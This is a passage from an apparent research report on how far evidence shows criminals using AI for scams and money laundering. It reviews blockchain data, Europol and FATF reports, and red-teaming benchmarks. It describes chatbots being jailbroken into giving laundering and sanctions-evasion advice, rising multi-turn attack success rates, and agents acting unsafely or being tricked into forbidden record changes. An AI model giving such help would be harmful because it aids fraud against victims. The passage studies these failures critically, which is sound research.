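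That study covers Chinese users and companies rather than scam crews, but it is the closest Chainalysis has come to measuring payments for language models specifically. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American developers released new models. Chainalysis says it cannot confirm the cause from its data, though the obvious explanation is that customers wanted to try the new models.

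### The $17 billion estimate and the income gap

Chainalysis identified at least $14 billion that cryptocurrency scams received in 2025 and projects that the figure will pass $17 billion. According to the firm's analysis in Asia Times, its yearly scam estimates grow by an average of 24% from one report to the next as it finds more scam wallets. The same increase would bring the 2025 figure to about $17.4 billion.

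The method has worked reasonably well so far. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and projected that it would reach $12.4 billion. A year later, the firm had found $12 billion. But revisions can be much larger than average. Its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023, which includes far more than scams, rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion in one year.

The projected total of $17 billion is often reported as money already stolen. Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, wrote that scammers were stealing a record $17 billion, and a heading in Burns Koven's testimony also gives that sum as stolen. TRM Labs identified $35 billion in scams for the same year. Both firms' totals include scams that didn't use AI.

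The comparison between linked and unlinked scams has three main results:

| Measure | Linked to an AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily income | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis also sorted scams by how quickly transfers arrived and how many dollars came in each day. It found that 76% of the linked scams were in the high group on both measures.

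The extra transfers suggest to Burns Koven that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once, and the larger sums suggest to her that it makes big scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first explanation better. Daily income and daily transfers are both about nine times higher, so the linked scams seem to have received more payments, not larger ones. This comparison is rough because it sets a median beside an average. A crew with nine times as many workers could also receive nine times as many payments, even without AI.

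### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI

A gap like this can appear even if the tools have no effect on income. Suppose 50 large scam crews earn $4 million each and 50 small ones earn $0.5 million each, with or without AI tools. Suppose also that 80% of the large crews buy the tools, but only 20% of the small ones do.

| | Large crews | Small crews | Total income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
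| Buy AI tools | 40 | 10 | $165 million | $3.3 million |
| Don't buy AI tools | 10 | 40 | $60 million | $1.2 million |

The buyers earn 2.75 times as much as the non-buyers only because most buyers are large crews. A large crew earns $4 million whether or not it buys the tools. If 90% of the large crews and 10% of the small ones bought tools, the ratio would be 4.3, close to the 4.5 that Chainalysis found.

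Large scam operations probably buy more AI tools because they can easily afford a $3,000 deepfake package and have the staff to use it. Some may have bought the tools only after they were already making a lot of money.

The way analysts link scams to AI sellers could widen the gap further. A scam that receives 35 transfers a day gives investigators many more chances to find its wallets than one that receives four. The more of a crew's wallets Chainalysis knows, the more likely the company is to notice a payment to an AI seller. A small crew could pay for the same software from a wallet that nobody has connected with it.

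Chainalysis's figures for other products are a good reason to doubt that AI tools themselves cause the higher earnings. The firm found that scams using phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites and collecting people's details) were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and that scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some of the phishing kits probably cost less than $500, according to the Asia Times text. Such a kit is unlikely to multiply a crew's income by 688. More likely, crews that buy supplies from professionals are much bigger and better organised than the average scam crew. The same is probably true, to some extent, of crews that buy AI tools.

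Chainalysis could test whether AI tools raise scam income by matching scam operations that had similar incomes before one of them bought a tool, then following both. If the buyer went on to earn more than the other, that would be much better evidence, though the buyer might have hired more workers at the same time. The firm already measures income per day, which corrects for how long a scam lasted but not for how many people worked on it.

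TRM Labs argues that fraud run by people grows with the number of staff, whereas AI-enabled fraud grows with computing power. That is a sensible reason to expect the tools to have some effect on income, but the blockchain comparison can't separate that effect from everything else that large crews do differently.

Both firms also have a commercial interest, since they sell tracing services to governments and financial companies. Chainalysis sells Alterya, an AI-based product that detects likely scam payments, and Burns Koven's testimony included a request that Congress have regulators encourage the use of such technology, with Alterya as an example. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the firms' findings, because the same business gives them data that almost nobody else has. But outsiders can't easily check which wallets the firms labelled or why.

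### What TRM Labs counts as AI-enabled crime

TRM Labs' best-known figures on AI and scams come mostly from people's reports, not from payments to AI sellers. They measure several different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 456% rise | User reports of scams involving generative AI, May 2024 to April 2025, against the previous 12 months |
| About 25-fold rise since 2022 | Scam reports that mention AI for any reason |
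| About 13-fold rise since 2022 | Scam reports in which AI was part of the scam |
| 17% | Crypto scams with active websites that claim to sell AI products |
| $158 billion | All illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025 |

The 456% figure in TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud* is based on reports to Chainabuse, the firm's public site for reporting fraud. Reports had already risen by 78% the year before. Part of the growth could come from victims becoming more aware of AI, or from more people using the site. The reports could also miss many cases, because many victims never find out that a scammer used AI.

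Roughly half of the 25-fold rise came from reports by victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to investigate a scam. Without those reports the rise was 13-fold, which shows how misleading a simple word count can be.

Even the 13-fold figure includes scams that mentioned AI only to attract victims. A scammer who advertises an "AI trading bot" may have only a website and a wallet. TRM Labs counts such AI-themed platforms together with deepfakes and chatbots, so the figure doesn't measure growth in scammers' use of language models.

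The loss figures are even less reliable. When TRM Labs published its index in August 2026, reported losses from deepfake scams that year were 263% higher than in all of 2025. Reported losses from AI scams also rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM Labs warns that the increase reflects a very small base and one unusually large report.

The $158 billion comes from TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) and is not specific to AI. Quinn, in *AI Fraud Surges 500% as Criminals Supercharge Operations*, linked a 500% rise in AI-enabled fraud to "more than $150 billion lost." That loss figure can't be right, because TRM Labs' total for scams of every kind was $35 billion.

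Claims about laundering can also go beyond the data. *Testimony of Ari Redbord* lists "autonomous laundering" among the threats that weren't possible before AI. Redbord, TRM Labs' head of policy, was urging Congress to support AI tools for law enforcement. The passage cites no case of autonomous laundering, so it describes an expectation.

### What a payment leaves out

If a crew sends $500 to someone who sells face-swap software, cloned voices and access to a language model, the transfer doesn't show which of these the crew bought. The amount might indicate which, but sellers offer discounts and customers pay in instalments.

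If the purchase was a chatbot, the ledger wouldn't show which model answered or what the crew asked it. The crew might have used the chatbot to translate love letters or to write to a money mule. They might also never have used it, because the product didn't work, the seller disappeared or the buyer planned to resell it. The buyer may also have received something other than what he paid for, as with the resellers who connected their customers to a different model.

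Chainalysis has acknowledged a similar limit in its research on malware. The Straits Times' *AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks* reports that the firm found hackers placing instructions for malicious software on blockchains about 11 times a day, up from two before powerful Chinese open-source models came out in mid-2025. Eric Jardine, the firm's head of research, said it could not determine from blockchain data how many of the attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. The timing is weak evidence that the models caused the increase, since state-backed hackers were also using the technique more.

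Blockchain ledgers are useful for showing who does business with whom. The guarantee marketplaces that host launderers also host sellers of AI software, so a scam crew can buy AI tools and laundering services in the same place. Chainalysis found that Taihe Gong, a suspected fraud group, had bought phishing kits and received payments from several Chinese-language laundering networks. Similar transfers could connect an AI seller, a scam crew and a laundering broker, but they wouldn't show that the broker used AI to launder the money.

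## What police and financial authorities have reported since 2023

Police and financial authorities can examine bank records and suspects' phones as well as blockchains. They have warned repeatedly about AI and money laundering since 2023, but in the cases they describe, criminals usually used AI to create deepfakes or invented identities. Four scenarios that an international body published in 2025 come closest to reporting the use of a language model in laundering. The body drew several of them from real cases but didn't say which.

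### Europol's first look at ChatGPT

Europol published its first paper on ChatGPT on 27 March 2023, about four months after the chatbot's release. It prepared the paper through workshops with its own specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology. According to TechMarketView's *Europol highlights the impact of generative AI on law enforcement* (2023), Europol chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used language model. eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* reports that the experts tested how the GPT-3.5 version responded to potentially criminal uses.

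Such a test can show what a chatbot will produce, but not that a criminal has asked for it. Europol's announcement, which appeared in Euro Security's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023), described the paper as an overview of "potential misuse" and an outlook on what might follow, so the paper is best read as an account of what Europol expected.

Europol's early 2023 assessment of ChatGPT concentrated on fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, not money laundering, according to Piracy Monitor's *Europol sees potential for ChatGPT AI to aid fraud, cybercrime and disinformation*. That focus was reasonable at the time, because ChatGPT could translate, hold a conversation and judge the mood of a text, all of which are useful to a scammer who writes to strangers. Translation can also help a launderer, but he still needs an account to put the money in.

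### Laundering in Europol's 2025 assessment

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on intelligence from the thousands of investigations that Europol supports each year, a much broader basis than the workshops. The previous edition came out in 2021, so this was the first since ChatGPT's release.

Some press coverage could suggest that AI was now handling criminals' payments. Gangs were turning to "AI-powered scams and payment systems", according to *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, a news report on the website of MCAC, a Maryland intelligence centre.

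In its chapter on new technology, Europol discussed generative AI and money laundering separately. It wrote that criminals use language models and other generative AI to write messages in several languages, target victims precisely and create malware. In a different paragraph, with no mention of AI, it wrote that criminals use blockchains and cryptocurrencies to make payments and launder proceeds. Both subjects come under a heading about "AI and other new technologies", so a reporter reading quickly could easily conflate them.

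In the chapter on criminal finance, however, Europol connected AI with laundering. It listed three technologies that help criminals obscure their transactions: cryptocurrencies, "AI-driven automation" and decentralised finance (lending and trading services that run on a blockchain without a bank). It wrote that criminals were already using these technologies to hide money laundering.

Europol then explained how launderers use chain-hopping, swap services and decentralised finance, but it didn't explain the AI-driven automation. Its example was ChipMixer, a mixer that police shut down in March 2023, the same month as the ChatGPT paper. ChipMixer turned customers' deposits into small tokens of equal value and mixed them, which ordinary software can do. It may have helped to launder 152,000 bitcoins.

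The phrase "AI-driven automation" could refer to an agent that sends transfers, a program that predicts which payments a bank will question, or a simple script labelled as AI. Europol doesn't mention a language model here. Its intelligence comes from real investigations, so it may well have had a case in mind. But readers have no case to examine, so the claim is little stronger as evidence than a prediction.

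Europol also reports that EU authorities confiscate only about 2% of criminal proceeds. At that rate, the criminals in the $10,000 example would lose $200. The low rate could help explain why launderers might be slow to replace methods that already work, though they might still use a chatbot to save time.

### AI and laundering in Europol's 2026 assessment

Europol returned to both subjects in its cybercrime assessment of April 2026. It describes each in some detail but never reports that criminals used AI to launder money:

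| Part of the assessment | Criminals' use of AI | Moving or hiding money |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal finance | None reported | Mixers, bridges, offshore exchanges and rented wallets |
| Automation and AI | Generative AI, bots and language models without safeguards | None reported |
| Online fraud | Call scripts, coding help and voice bots | Accounts at online-only banks that sign up customers quickly |
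| Ransomware | Tools that help assemble malicious code | Laundering infrastructure that several gangs share |
| Forecasts | Agents that could run whole crimes | Exchanges with weak controls, and online-only banks |

Much of the laundering described in the finance section is already automatic. Launderers in a hurry use mixers and exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain. These exchanges trade with customers from a pool of coins and set the price with a formula, so a swap settles immediately without an employee's approval. An older method, in which several users combine their coins in a single transaction, can take an hour per round.

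None of this requires a language model. Cryptomixer had been running since 2016, about six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had mixed more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin by the time police shut it down in November 2025.

Other methods in the same section depend on people. Minors rent out their wallets or accept "gifts" of cryptocurrency from criminals, sometimes without knowing that they are laundering money. Cash desks exchange cryptocurrency for banknotes. Europol doesn't report any criminal using a chatbot to write the offers to minors, though a chatbot could do this.

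In the section on AI, Europol describes language models on the dark web that criminals have built or adapted to answer without the usual restrictions. Criminals can improve these models with malware samples, or with guides to running scams and hiding servers. Europol's examples don't include guides to laundering, though those would presumably work just as well.

The fraud chapter makes the most concrete claims about language models. Europol reports that fraud networks use generative AI for coding help and scripts for call-centre operators, and use voice bots to screen potential victims before a person takes over. Citing industry intelligence, it adds that criminals often rely on public chatbots whose safeguards they have bypassed. These claims probably rest on direct observation by investigators or companies, although Europol doesn't identify the cases. The scripts and voice bots help persuade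 victims to pay, and Europol doesn't specify what the code is for.

Europol mentions AI and laundering together in two other places. At the start of its first chapter, it describes how ransomware gangs launder payments through offshore exchanges and privacy-focused cryptocurrencies, then warns that AI poses "several future threats". Later it notes that different gangs share some laundering infrastructure and that AI coding tools make it easier for them to switch to new malware. Neither passage describes criminals using AI to launder money.

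Europol is less consistent about AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks. It calls them a "developing driver for crime" in the fraud chapter, but writes in the closing chapter that criminals have "already begun" to use agents that can conduct "entire criminal workflows" with little or no human involvement. For a scam, such a workflow would include moving the money.

But a criminal can give a capable agent just one task, and Europol doesn't describe an agent that laundered anything. *IOCTA 2026*, Riehle's (2026) summary for a European criminal law journal, treats the passage as a warning about the future, which fits the rest of the assessment better.

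### Deepfakes on both sides of the payment

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, held a roundtable on AI in June 2025. That October, FATF (2025) announced that it had agreed a "Horizon Scan" of how criminals can exploit generative AI and AI agents. The resulting document, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, combines cases from national authorities with scenarios and forecasts, which are not documented cases.

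In the most relevant case, fraudsters made a fake news broadcast about a fraudulent company, in which well-known presenters reported that it was about to sell shares to the public. Banks, cryptocurrency businesses and members of the public reported the scheme to the country's financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions.

Authorities traced the victims' money into a central account and from there into cryptocurrency wallets. The fraudsters had registered with the wallet provider under a synthetic identity and used deepfakes to pass its identity checks, which made the real owner harder to find. AI therefore helped them obtain the money and hide who controlled it.

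This account doesn't involve a chatbot, but it is better evidence than a forecast because authorities followed actual money. FATF says the fraudsters used deepfakes for identity checks, yet it describes the wallets as "un-hosted", which normally means that the owner controls the wallet directly and no company checks the owner's identity. Outsiders can't resolve this apparent contradiction because FATF names neither the country nor the wallet provider. FATF also doesn't explain how investigators established that the fraudsters had used deepfakes.

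Authorities elsewhere described criminals who combined details from stolen identity documents with suspects' own information. They used these hybrid identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition, much as in the account-opening frauds FinCEN described in 2024. Including a suspect's details could help if, for instance, the bank later asks the customer to appear on camera.

In a third case, a bank noticed unusual amounts, volumes and timings in a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from another high-risk customer. The bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

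A fictitious business can give criminal money a plausible origin, so this case resembles the last stage of laundering. But FATF doesn't say where the company's money came from, and it reports no convictions. Although FATF presents the case as an example of how banks deal with the risks of generative AI, the company's use of AI is at most an inference, because someone could have reused a background with ordinary photo-editing software.

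Financial intelligence units also look for accounts that receive money soon after opening and pay it out immediately, and for several customers who share a device. FATF lists both as signs that can help expose deepfakes. But they are also typical of mule accounts in general, so more reports of them wouldn't necessarily mean that launderers were using more AI.

Europol told the roundtable that both unskilled criminals and highly skilled people who run laundering and fraud schemes for organised crime were exploiting AI. However, its examples of skilled use do not involve laundering. They include copying a victim's fingerprints, browser behaviour and login details to hijack accounts. A launderer could use a hijacked account, but the examples do not cover what criminals do after taking control of one.

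### Four scenarios, several of them partly real

FATF then sets out four ways in which criminals might use AI to launder money or evade sanctions. A language model would suit some of this work much better than the rest:

| Scenario | What the AI does | Where a language model would fit |
|---|---|---|
| False paperwork | Produces invoices and other records so that transfers look like payments for services | Most of the work, which is text |
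| Automated transactions | Shops, gambles, makes deposits and moves small sums between accounts | Planning, though scripts could make the transfers |
| Mule network | Recruits and manages mules and moves money through hundreds of their accounts | Messages to mules |
| Sanctions advice | Searches laws and company structures and ranks routes for funds and goods | Research and advice |

FATF names language models only in the last scenario, in which a specialist at a small firm that sets up trusts and companies uses them with a searchable collection of legal texts. The Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's report did a simpler version of this when he had Claude work out a chain of middlemen.

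The first scenario is closer to ordinary scam laundering. A broker with a false invoice, like the one for software sales described earlier, could have a chatbot write a supporting contract and correspondence with an imaginary customer. Forgers can already do this by hand, but a chatbot would save them time and might make the documents more consistent.

According to FATF, "several" of the four scenarios come from real cases. That should mean at least two, but some details in those could still be invented. In the mule scenario, criminals launder millions of dollars a month through gambling platforms and hundreds of bank accounts. Police have found many mule networks that worked without AI, so the scenario could combine accounts and gambling from a police file with invented AI agents. Police may also have found the agents.

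FATF gives no country, date, suspect or model for any of the scenarios, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The scenarios deserve more weight than a forecast because several include real events, but they can't count as observations of AI use in laundering until someone identifies the cases.

One forecast in the same document is that launderers could train a model on large numbers of normal transactions and use it to generate transfers that look legitimate, such as 40 payments on the last Friday of the month that resemble wages. This would require a model that learns patterns in financial data rather than a chatbot. Another forecast is that AI agents could run a whole laundering operation and reroute money whenever a bank became suspicious.

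FATF introduces the first idea as something that "future money launderers" could do. Two pages later, without presenting new evidence, it writes in the present tense that AI lets criminals generate such patterns and get past banks' monitoring. Quoting only the later sentence would present an expectation as a report of actual use.

### What the authorities added in 2026

Member countries have observed that more and more online fraud schemes arrange the laundering from the outset, according to FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (February 2026). These schemes use money mules, accounts in other people's names and bought accounts. This matches the $10,000 example, in which the broker finds a mule before the victim pays.

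In its announcement of the paper, FATF (2026) reported that 156 jurisdictions, or 90% of those it had assessed, consider fraud a major laundering risk. The only criminal use of AI it mentioned was deepfakes, and it said more about how banks and financial intelligence units use machine learning to detect fraud.

Interpol, the international police organisation, has also been concerned about deepfakes. Its 2024 report *Beyond Illusions*, which FATF cites in the horizon scan, is about the threat from synthetic media. FATF planned to discuss its own fraud work at an Interpol and UNODC summit in Vienna in March 2026.

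In July, FATF's review of cryptocurrency regulation found that 83% of the jurisdictions surveyed had passed laws requiring cryptocurrency businesses to send the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer, but many had yet to put these laws into practice. According to ANI's *FATF: Criminals Exploit Virtual Asset Regulation Gaps* (2026), FATF also highlighted emerging risks from decentralised finance, stablecoins such as tether, and AI-enabled scams. The first two risks concern the movement of money, while AI is again linked to the scam itself.

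In October, GCFFC, a coalition of authorities, banks, technology firms and charities, made a broader claim. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), its summary of a meeting of about 170 people in Vilnius, describes criminals renting "fraud kits, laundering services, and AI agents". The sentence cites no case, so it doesn't establish that anyone has rented an agent to launder money. Criminals could, for example, rent the agents only to write to victims.

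FATF's most detailed work on the subject is its November 2026 report on scam compounds, which draws on more than 100 case studies. Operators move and launder money through cash, mule accounts, informal transfer services and cryptocurrency, according to The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action*. Some compounds have their own cryptocurrency exchange desks. FATF found that AI-generated content, deepfakes and automation make scams cheaper, faster and harder for victims to recognise, but AI isn't among the listed ways of moving and laundering money.

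The Tribune describes evidence only of where the money went, though "automation" could include software that moves money. In one case, investigators used blockchain analysis to trace more than $100 million from victims to a group of wallets that they attributed to a compound, then through laundering networks towards the points where criminals cashed out.

FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said launderers in Thailand could move scam money out of the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took 20 hours on average to realise what had happened, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Even if an AI agent cut the five minutes to one, it would make little difference to a victim who notices the next day, but it could matter more where a bank's own systems try to stop the transfer.

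Thomson said that AI made impersonations convincing, and that instant payments and cryptocurrency helped criminals move the money quickly and hide it. This is only a summary from a press conference, but the report he was describing is based on an unusually large number of cases.

### What prosecutors would need to prove

Court cases may not supply the detail that these assessments lack, because a laundering prosecution usually depends on where the money came from, what the defendant knew and how he handled it. If a forged invoice made stolen money look like sales income, the prosecutor has to prove that the invoice was false, but it may not matter whether a chatbot wrote it. In the OnlyFake case, prosecutors obtained a guilty plea without needing to settle whether AI had made the forgeries.

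According to FATF, one jurisdiction is considering changes to its criminal code that would treat the use of AI as a distinct form of crime and possibly as grounds for a heavier sentence. Prosecutors there would then have to show that a defendant had used AI, and their evidence would be much more useful than a general warning. FATF expects that courts will need expert witnesses, and that large amounts of AI-generated material could make it harder to establish where evidence came from.

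A chatbot history could be useful evidence even under existing law, because it may show what someone knew. Many money mules claim they thought they had a legitimate job. A mule who had asked a chatbot whether he could go to prison for forwarding scam money would find that harder to argue, although an honest person who had just become suspicious might ask the same thing.

Data from a laundering service would be less likely to contain such questions. Police seized more than 12 terabytes of data when they shut down Cryptomixer, according to Europol. This data might help investigators connect customers with transfers, but customers who used a chatbot would have done so elsewhere.

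## What laboratory tests measured and predicted

Researchers can test whether a chatbot would help a money launderer by asking it themselves. In their tests, most chatbots refused openly criminal requests about money but answered many of them when testers tried harder to get an answer. The tests measured what the models wrote or did in a simulation, not whether any of it would have helped someone hide real money.

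### Strise's demonstration

Strise, a Norwegian company, ran two experiments with ChatGPT, which Cooban reported for CNN in *ChatGPT can be tricked into telling people how to commit crimes*. In September 2024, ChatGPT gave advice on laundering money across borders. In October, it listed methods that could help businesses evade sanctions, including those against Russia.

Marit Rødevand, Strise's co-founder, said ChatGPT was "like having a corrupt financial adviser on your desktop", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's ChatGPT can be tricked into being an 'accessory' to money laundering*. She also stressed that it took little effort because ChatGPT was just an app on her phone. If she was right, people who once had to find and pay a crooked professional could now get similar help at home. OpenAI replied that its latest model was significantly better than earlier ones at resisting deliberate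 attempts to obtain unsafe content.

Strise sells anti-money-laundering software to banks and other financial firms, so it benefits when they worry about new ways to launder money. It also discussed the experiment on a podcast. In The Laundry's *Can ChatGPT teach me to launder money*, Rødevand and a colleague talked about how easily ChatGPT gave money-laundering advice and how compliance staff could use generative AI.

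The result could be true despite Strise's interest, but a demonstration shows only that ChatGPT could give such advice, not how often it did. The advice may also have been useless to a professional launderer, who already knows how to move money across borders.

### How often chatbots comply with plain requests

To find out how often a model helps, researchers use a refusal benchmark, which is a fixed set of harmful requests. They send every request to the model, and a grader, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful. The compliance rate is then:

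compliance rate = harmful answers ÷ requests

A model that gives harmful answers to 20 of 29 requests has a compliance rate of 69%. Testers usually call this rate the attack success rate when they are trying to get around refusals.

Several recent benchmarks cover money laundering. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write requests about ten financial crimes for *FinTrust*. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based many of the requests in *FinSafetyBench* on Chinese court judgments. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) worked with financial experts on the requests in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, which cover banking, trading, payments and cryptocurrency.

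| Benchmark | Requests | Place of laundering | Models | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 | One of 10 crimes | 11 | GPT-4.1 mini, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Hou and colleagues | 1,881, in English and Chinese | One of 11 crimes, alongside 3 types of ethical violation | 6, plus 2 on a smaller sample | Qwen3-32B, which had to give 10 out of 10 for an answer to count |
| Dimino and colleagues | 989 | 29 requests, with another 29 on sanctions evasion | 9 | Majority of three models |

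Most of the models that Hu and colleagues tested resisted plain requests. In the main test by Hou and colleagues, the general-purpose models complied with almost none, though XuanYuan, a Chinese model specialized in finance, complied more often. These results suggest that a launderer who openly asked a mainstream chatbot for help would usually not have received it.

That forecast covers only requests that sound criminal. Hou and colleagues kept a request only if one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, consistently refused it. They then tested that model along with five others, so it was almost certain to do well on plain requests. A launderer who wants an invoice for software sales, or a polite message to an account holder, has no reason to mention stolen money. The filter would probably have removed such requests because the model would answer them, although they resemble the mundane paperwork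 that Claude produced for the Russian procurement manager.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the requests and GPT-4.1 mini to grade the answers. Both models, which belong to the same family, were also among the models tested. If they share a blind spot, the benchmark could miss it.

### How much depends on the grader

Grading the same answers in different ways can produce very different rates. Hou and colleagues graded one set of answers from Qwen2.5 in four ways, and the rate ranged from 80% to 96% for financial crimes in English and from 67% to 97% for ethical violations in Chinese.

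A keyword search gave the lowest figure for the English crimes and the highest for the Chinese ethical violations, so its errors were not consistently too high or too low. The main grader was more reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 93.6% of the answers they checked.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as harmful. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) describes CNFinBench, another financial benchmark that covers laundering. Its grading rules deduct two points from an answer that discusses concepts such as the phases of laundering. A chatbot that refused to help a launderer but explained placement, layering and integration, as UNODC does, would lose points under those rules. The graders that Dimino and colleagues used could instead give it credit for a "safe alternative", their term for a refusal with general educational guidance.

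When a test has only 29 requests about laundering, a disagreement over one answer changes the rate by 3.4 percentage points. Dimino and colleagues publish rates only for all 989 requests together, including those about insurance fraud and discriminatory lending, so readers can't tell from them whether models are stricter or more lenient about laundering than about other financial crimes.

The one laundering request the researchers printed is for an overview of the three stages of money laundering and the warning signs that banks look for, which a compliance trainee could also ask for. The researchers deliberately made the printed examples harmless, which is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how criminal the actual requests were.

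### What happens when testers persist

In a red-team test, testers try to get a model to do what it should refuse. Hou and colleagues used three attack methods and averaged the results. For financial crimes in English, the compliance rate ranged from 32% for Meta's LLaMA-3 to 94% for Mistral Small. They also tried one method on two more powerful models, with 25 requests for each type of crime. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 complied with 35% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 89%.

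These rates are high for such a strict grader. But OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the GPT-5.1 figure may not hold for its current products. Hou and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen2.5 and found the one more than twice the size slightly easier to attack, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

Across all six models in the main test, the highest rates were for misappropriation of funds and false invoicing, which launderers also use. Hou and colleagues suggest that models are good at explaining such crimes because they learned from court cases and regulators' reports that describe the procedures in detail. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a launderer could find much of the same information without a chatbot.

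The syndicates that run scam compounds are mostly Chinese, so it matters whether models are easier to attack in Chinese. On average, attacks involving financial crimes succeeded 74% of the time in Chinese and 69% in English. But three of the six models were easier to attack in English, so a Chinese-speaking launderer would have had an advantage with only some of them.

Dimino and colleagues tested how nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, respond when an attacker keeps going for up to five rounds. The compliance rate was between 53% and 92% in the first round and between 80% and 99.5% by the fifth.

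The models worked under standing instructions that encouraged frank answers, so even the first-round figures don't measure how they respond to plain requests. The testers also left out the largest models, which would have needed much more computing power. They argue that financial firms often prefer smaller models because these are cheaper and easier to control. A criminal might like them because a developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can improve ChatGPT's refusals or ban a user.

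The figures rise with each round partly because they are cumulative. A request counts as a failure for the model if any answer so far was harmful. This is a realistic way to count, since a criminal needs only one useful answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving way on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gives way at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

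Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates the effect. One tested model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, complied with 53% of requests in the first round and 96% by the fifth.

A compliance rate treats every harmful answer as equally bad, which is why Dimino and colleagues also devised a risk-adjusted score. Their three graders rate each harmful answer as low, medium or high in severity, which counts as ⅓, ⅔ or 1. When all three agree that an answer is harmful, the score for it is:

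−0.5 × severity × disclaimer factor

The disclaimer factor is 1 if the answer contains no legal or ethical warning, and 0.8 if all three graders noticed one. A detailed, high-severity answer with no warning therefore scores −0.5, and a medium-severity one with a warning scores about −0.27. An answer that offers a safe alternative scores 0.5, and a refusal with no alternative scores 0. Disagreement among the graders lowers the score slightly.

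By the fifth round, Nemotron-3-Nano had given harmful answers to 96% of the requests and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 80%, but their average scores were almost the same, at −0.266 and −0.271. Nemotron's harmful answers must have been milder on average, or the graders must have agreed less about them. The compliance rates alone would have made Nemotron look much more dangerous. However, three models judged severity from the text, and a bank could still stop a laundering plan that they found convincing.

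### Models that carry out tasks

Agents can use tools such as a browser or a payment system, so tests of them imply a more serious forecast, in which a model carries out a job for a criminal.

The best-known early test was AgentHarm, from 2024. It consists of 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories of harm that include fraud, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Each task requires an agent to combine two to eight simulated tools. GPT-4o completed about half of the harmful tasks without an attack on its safeguards. Under attack, its compliance rose to 73% and its refusals fell from 49% to 14%.

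*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports a newer run with a version of AgentHarm that has 208 scenarios in eight categories. Claude behaved safely in 75% of the fraud scenarios, and only its copyright result was worse, at 57%. The paper attributes both results to requests that use harmless-sounding professional language, which would apply to a lot of laundering too. But the categories averaged only 26 scenarios each, and fraud is not the same as laundering the proceeds.

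The same paper warns that when a chatbot replies that it doesn't have the tools in a scenario, automatic keyword grading can count the reply as compliance. Some high compliance rates could therefore reflect confused replies rather than agreement to help.

Later benchmarks tested agents on a wider range of work. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments, and none of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety. SafePro, from 2026, covers 275 tasks from 51 occupations, and most models acted unsafely in about half or more of them. These scores combine many kinds of harm, so they suggest that agents are generally not careful enough, but they don't measure whether agents would launder money.

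A developer's tests of its own model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), show how much the result depends on the set-up. In the static version, the testers wrote the earlier steps of a task themselves and stopped at a point where the next step would be unsafe. The model only had to decide whether to take it. In the dynamic version, another model interacted with the agent as the task unfolded, and a third judged what the agent did. The rates of harmful compliance were:

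| Model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9% | 47.0% |

Inkling 1T never took the unsafe step in the static tests but complied in more than a third of the dynamic ones. The static results alone would suggest that these models hardly ever help with harmful tasks. A laundering job would be more like the dynamic tests, because the person giving the instructions can react to what the agent does.

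Beam has the lowest rate in the dynamic test, but its developer designed and ran the comparison, so an independent check would be useful. The rates combine all the harm categories in the test, with no separate figure for financial crime.

### Tricking the bank's own AI

Banks have begun to use AI agents to check customers and process transactions. A launderer who can deceive one of these agents might not need a chatbot of his own, and getting a false account approved would help him more than most advice.

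In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workplaces based on real regulatory cases. Six of the workplaces involve compliance and anti-money-laundering work. The AI agents could change records in a database, and an attack succeeded only if it caused a forbidden change or another observable violation. This makes the results more reliable than those based on a grader's opinion of a text.

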